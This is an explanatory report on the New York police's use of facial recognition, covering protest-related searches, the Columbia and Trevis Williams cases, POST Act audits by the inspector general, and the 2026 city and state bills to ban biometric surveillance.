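Amnesty and S.T.O.P. published their initial findings in a November 2025 press release, Amnesty International's *USA*. Some concern the department as a whole. From 2019 to April 2020, it spent more than $5 million on facial recognition. The groups say it stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high, but they do not give the rate. They also say officers worked with the US Marshals Service to have a facial recognition company surveil a private Instagram account, in violation of department policy.

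Only two of the nine findings date from June 2020. On 3 June, police decided to keep monitoring the accounts of a "controversial protestor on twitter", although, according to the groups, they acknowledged that there was no threat or emergency. The press release does not say that police ran a facial recognition search in that case. It says they did run one on 5 June, when they identified a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social media. The groups do not say where the probe image came from, but police had found this person online, so it is at least as likely to have been a profile picture as an image from a street camera.

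The other incidents came before the protests. On New Year's Eve 2019, police used facial recognition on people who had posted about Times Square, including one who wrote that the celebration there "is da BOMB". In February 2020, they appear to have used it to identify and arrest someone over graffiti reading "FTP", short for "fuck the police". In April, they appear to have used it to identify two singers in a music video. Footage from an Argus camera is not mentioned in any of the nine findings.

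The press release mixes quotations from the documents with the groups' interpretation. For example, Amnesty calls the "cops should die" post hyperbole, but an officer might have read it as a threat. Amnesty also presents the graffiti arrest as selective enforcement against a critic, but graffiti can be a crime regardless of its message. To judge these claims, a reader would need to see the surrounding correspondence and know how police treated similar posts or graffiti with no political content.

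The best-documented example of profiling took place at the same New Year's Eve celebration. Police searched for two men after a complaint that they "had no females with them, were not dancing like everyone else". One of them had also shouted into his phone in "a Middle Eastern language". S.T.O.P.'s *Amnesty Newsletter* says that police used facial recognition solely because people spoke a different language or wore culturally distinctive clothes. The quoted complaint gives other reasons and does not mention clothes, but none of its reasons is evidence of a crime. If police had nothing else, the search is hard to reconcile with the department's description of facial recognition as a tool for criminal investigations. JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal 'surveillance abuses'* summarised the findings without a police response.

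### The fire marshal's search

A case from 2024 is known in more detail because a judge examined the emails behind the search. Police were looking for a man accused of assault at a pro-Palestinian protest at Columbia University on 20 April. They had a still from surveillance video, but their own software found no match, so they posted the picture on Instagram. On 3 June a fire marshal emailed a detective to say he had run it "through our facial". He had used Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches pictures from the web, and it had matched the still to photographs from a 2022 high school graduation.

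According to Judge Valentina Morales's decision, published by FindLaw as *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*, the detective replied with the name of the defendant, Zuhdi Ahmed. The marshal obtained Ahmed's driver's licence photograph, which police could not normally get without a court's permission. Police altered the length of his neck in the photograph and showed it among other pictures to the complainant, who picked him out. Prosecutors had no other evidence connecting Ahmed to the incident.

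The department could still say it had not arrested anyone "solely" on a computer match, since the complainant had also identified Ahmed. But everyone in the case agreed that police would not have found him without the Clearview search and the licence photograph. Morales wrote that these steps clearly violated police policy, because the search went far beyond the department's own photo repository. She dismissed the case in June 2025 because prosecutors had not handed over required evidence in time, so she did not have to decide whether the search was lawful.

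When the news site THE CITY asked about the search, the police referred the site's questions to the fire department. A fire department spokesperson said that approved marshals have access to Clearview and work closely with the police, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which had represented Ahmed, sued the fire department to get its records.

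Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter to the police inspector general, describes a second possible way around the rules. Legal Aid's lawyers said that a unit in the police Intelligence Division sometimes finds matches after the Facial Identification Section has found none. They did not know which photographs the unit searches. One such match, in a case unrelated to protest, led to the wrongful arrest of Trevis Williams.

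Ahmed's case is the closest to what Amnesty had warned about, because the search began with a picture from a surveillance camera. The decision does not identify the camera's owner. Camera ownership is also unclear in a second Columbia case, in which a protester threw red paint on a campus statue in September 2024. Police used camera networks and facial recognition to find a suspect, according to court documents obtained by The Intercept (2026). The Intercept considers such methods typical of how police pursued pro-Palestinian protesters over relatively minor crimes.

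### Do the cameras keep people away from protests?

Amnesty argues that surveillance has a chilling effect, because people who fear that police will identify, track or harass them may decide not to protest. This could be true even if searches are rare, because the effect depends on what people think might happen to them. Somebody who watched the siege of Ingram's apartment could reasonably decide that a march was not worth the risk.

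The evidence for it is thin, however. Amnesty's website describes Ingram's case, which shows what can happen to someone who protests but not whether anyone else stayed at home. Ahmed said after his arrest, "I now think differently about the things I post online", but he was talking about posting rather than marching, and he had been through a prosecution that few protesters ever face.

The route analysis can't show whether cameras deter people from protesting. All four sites had nearly complete coverage, so there is no site with few cameras to compare them with. People marched there anyway, but nobody knows how many more would have come without the cameras. Researchers would have to ask people who considered going whether they knew about the cameras and whether that changed their minds. They would also need to separate fear of cameras from fear of arrest, violence or what police can find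 online. Someone alarmed by Ahmed's case, for example, has as much reason to worry about old graduation photographs as about street cameras.

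## How has the map been used in the campaign for city legislation?

Amnesty International wanted the City Council to ban facial recognition by the police and other government agencies, and it used its interactive map to direct residents to write to their council member. By December 2026 the Council had not passed a ban on police use. The bill with the most support would restrict businesses but not the police.

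### The map and the coalition

Letters to council members leave little public record, so it is hard to tell how many residents wrote because of the map or whether their letters changed anyone's mind. The evidence the campaign now presents to the public is easier to see.

Amnesty, S.T.O.P., the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Legal Aid Society sit on the steering committee of Ban the Scan, a coalition of 27 groups that shares the name of Amnesty's own campaign. The coalition's home page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, leads with the 22,000 or more searches that police ran between 2016 and 2019. It also cites wrongful arrests, businesses that scan their customers, and the bans that Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis have passed. It says that biometric surveillance falls disproportionately on nonwhite, Muslim, immigrant and LGBTQ+ New Yorkers,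 but does not cite the map for this. The search count suits a campaign against police searches better than the map's data does, because it measures what police did.

Some of the legislation is also older than the map. In 2020 State Senator Brad Hoylman introduced a bill to prohibit police from using any biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*. He was responding to a New York Times investigation of police use of Clearview AI. The Council passed the POST Act that year, before Amnesty's volunteers began tagging cameras.

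The main Council bill dates from 2023, so the map could have influenced it. But a more obvious cause of the bill's recent progress is Madison Square Garden, whose owner, James Dolan, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers with cases against the venue. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) describes an August rally outside the arena where speakers talked about barred visitors, a data breach and misidentified shoppers. The article does not mention Amnesty's map.

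### What the law requires now

The POST Act is mainly a disclosure law. It requires police to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology, setting out what the technology can do, the rules for using it and any disparate impact on groups protected by the city's human rights law. Police must publish a draft at least 90 days before they start using a new technology, but they do not need the Council's permission to use it.

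The Act also requires the inspector general for the police, whose office belongs to the city's Department of Investigation, to check annually whether police follow these policies. The first assessment, NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), found that police had largely met the letter of the law, but that most of the policies were too generic for the office to audit whether police followed them. Many used the same wording about how long police keep data and who else can see it. Police had also written single policies for whole groups of technologies, which let them add a new device to a group and use it immediately, without public notice.

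The report found another gap that bears directly on Amnesty's argument. The Act requires police to disclose the disparate impact of each policy, not of the technology itself, so they could comply without saying whether their cameras or searches fall more heavily on Black neighbourhoods. Five of the 36 policies, including the one on facial recognition, went further than the law required.

The inspector general also linked cameras to facial recognition, as Amnesty had nine months earlier, but used the example of subway passengers who pass hundreds of cameras. Two of the report's 15 recommendations dealt specifically with facial recognition. One called for written limits on how specialists may alter a probe image, and the other called for regular audits of the unit that runs the searches.

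Altered images were a known problem. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law, had obtained 3,700 pages of police records after more than two years of litigation. According to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, she found that police had searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson instead of a grainy picture of a suspect.

The next audit, which the NYC Department of Investigation published in May 2024, covered five technologies that police had introduced the year before, including a robot dog and a mobile biometric app. Police accepted five of its seven recommendations and rejected two, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025), a summary of testimony to the Council in February 2025. By April 2025 the Council was trying to tighten the rules, Kim (2025) reported in *NYC Council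 Seeks to Tighten Oversight of NYPD Surveillance Technologies*. It amended the POST Act with Local Law 56 of 2025, which changed the oversight of facial recognition searches but did not stop them. The NYPD revised its facial recognition policy on 4 February 2026 to comply.

### The inspector general's report of November 2026

In a report published on 17 November 2026, the inspector general again found that police largely comply with the POST Act, but identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The investigation commissioner, Nadia Shihata, said there was room to "strengthen transparency and control". A police spokesperson said the department was reviewing the report.

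The trade press has reported more striking figures, which need checking against the report itself. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, relays an article in Biometric Update. It says that the police Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and that about a third of searches by a different unit, the Intelligence Division, lacked the supervisor's review that police policy requires.

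CaraComp's headline gives this as 8,700 skipped checks. That figure is probably a mistake, because it is a third of 26,000, and those 26,000 searches were not the Intelligence Division's.

If the figure of 26,000 searches in 2025 is right, police now search far more often than they did when Amnesty began its campaign. The 22,000 searches cited on the coalition's home page cover three years, or roughly 7,300 a year, and the 2025 total would be about three and a half times that.

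The missing reviews may matter more than the total. In its August 2025 letter, which the November report includes, the Legal Aid Society had already complained about the Intelligence Division's matches and asked for an investigation as part of the next annual audit. It also said that a unit in the division had failed to document its searches properly (Legal Aid Society, 2025). If a third of the division's searches really had no review, the weakness Legal Aid identified went well beyond one case.

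### The bills in December 2026

| Bill | Whom it would bind | Known support | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Int 0213-2026 (city) | Businesses open to the public | 28 of 51 council members, the mayor, Ban the Scan | Sent to the technology committee in March 2026; still not passed on 13 November |
| Int 0428-2026 (city) | Private residential buildings | Ban the Scan | Sent to the technology committee in March 2026 |
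| S5609/A1045, S8223/A6363, S8004/A6211 and S9643/A6720 (state) | Between them, police, landlords, businesses open to the public and schools | Ban the Scan | Active, according to the coalition |

Neither of the two city bills would apply to the police. Ban the Scan says that its Council bills also cover "city government", but it lists only these two. Its home page gives a total of seven city and state bills but lists six. A separate bill on city agencies would explain both discrepancies, but the coalition's page gives no bill number for one.

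Int 0213 is the closest to becoming law. It would stop arenas, stores and other businesses from identifying customers by face, iris, voice, fingerprint or gait, and from selling or sharing the data. Customers could sue, with damages of up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. On 3 August, Guerrero (2026) reported in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* that 26 council members backed the bill, the most since 2023. The Council's Progressive Caucus then endorsed it, and by 14 August it had 28 sponsors.

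That is a majority, but the bill also needs the support of the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin. Lane reported in August that Menin had not endorsed it and that her office said only that it was going through the legislative process. On 13 November S.T.O.P. welcomed the Council's ban on surveillance pricing, the use of customers' own data to set what they pay, and again called on the Council to ban facial recognition in businesses.

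Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration endorsed Int 0213 at the August rally, where Samuel Levine, the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, said, "It's time to ban the scan". Amnesty had used that slogan against police surveillance, but Levine was talking about what businesses do to consumers. According to a S.T.O.P. press release of 5 November, Mamdani himself backed the bill in a WIRED interview, calling it an "important response" to Dolan's use of the technology. Neither endorsement covered a ban on police use. The mayor appoints the police commissioner, so Mamdani could press for stricter limits on searches without waiting for the Council.

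Businesses may be an easier target than the police. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group in the coalition, argued at the rally that far fewer rules govern Dolan's surveillance than the government's. Stores respond that the technology catches repeat shoplifters and keeps prices down, and landlords say it keeps tenants safe. A council member can resist those claims more easily than a police department's account of a murder investigation.

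Int 0213 would do little about the exposure Amnesty mapped, even if it passes. Most of the cameras volunteers counted were on buildings, and the bill, as Lane describes it, restricts face scanning but not filming. A shop could still give police ordinary video, and police could still use a frame as a probe image. The bill's ban on sharing biometric data would help with a different fear, reported by Guerrero, that face scans held by businesses could reach immigration authorities, though the bill's sponsor, Shahana Hanif, acknowledged that this risk was theoretical.

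A ban on police use is more clearly part of the campaign in the state legislature, where the coalition says one of its four bills covers law enforcement. That bill is probably S5609/A1045, because the coalition lists it first among the bills and police first among the targets. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the end of the two-year legislative term on 31 December 2026.

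### Ban it or regulate it?

Supporters of a ban now use the case of Trevis Williams as a central example. In April 2025 police arrested him over an act of public lewdness in Manhattan after a facial recognition search. The suspect was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. According to The Chief, he spent two days in custody, and prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Legal Aid counts Williams among seven people it has seen wrongly arrested in facial recognition cases over five years.

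As in the Columbia case, police had a witness as well as a facial recognition match. Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) reports that the witness picked Williams's photograph from an array. This was weak confirmation, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect, and a witness may well choose such a person whether or not they are guilty. Checking Williams's height or whereabouts would have been a more independent test.

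Seven known cases are few compared with tens of thousands of searches. The true number is probably higher, since Legal Aid sees only its own clients and a defendant may never learn that a search took place. Neither figure gives an error rate, which would require following a sample of matches to find out how many led police to the wrong person.

Opponents of a ban can reply that the Williams arrest was a failure of police work. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, takes this view of cases in Florida, where police treated possible matches as grounds for arrest when they should have investigated further. The remedy would then be to enforce the rule that a match is only a lead, but New York's police already had that rule when they arrested Williams. Legal Aid's Diane Akerman accuses them of "actively subverting their own rules".

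Racial bias is the second main argument for a ban. CaraComp cites research that found higher rates of false matches for Black people and women. Police answer that the technology has improved, and in November 2023 they revised the disparate-impact section of their policy to say so. Better software should reduce obvious mistakes, but it would not change who is in the database. Police search mainly among photographs of people they have arrested, so innocent people from groups they arrest more often are more likely to be wrongly matched. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects to the surveillance itself and considers police use too dangerous even if the software is fully accurate.

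Police, however, told FOX 5 NY that facial recognition had produced leads that helped them identify murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people. In 2020 a deputy police commissioner, Jessica McRorie, said that "to not use technology like this would be negligent". The inspector general's 2022 report also accepted that surveillance technology can help to find suspects and missing people. This is a serious argument against a total ban, which would stop police from looking up someone over a minor offence at a protest but would also make them lose leads in murder cases. But a count of leads, even if police published one, would not show how many cases they could have solved by other means.

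Regulation might allow the most valuable searches and stop the rest. Janoski (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that sponsors of a New Jersey bill on police use of the technology want to learn how police use it before they decide on restrictions. New York has been trying to learn this since 2020, and the results so far are discouraging. An inspector general could not carry out a proper audit in 2022 and was still finding gaps in oversight and record keeping in 2026.

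However, the POST Act was not a strong test of regulation, because it required police to describe their rules but let them decide what those rules were. The Council could instead limit searches to serious violent crimes and missing people, require a judge's approval, or make police tell every defendant about a search. Requiring a judge's approval might not have prevented the Williams arrest, but a limit to serious violent crimes would have ruled out a search over public lewdness.
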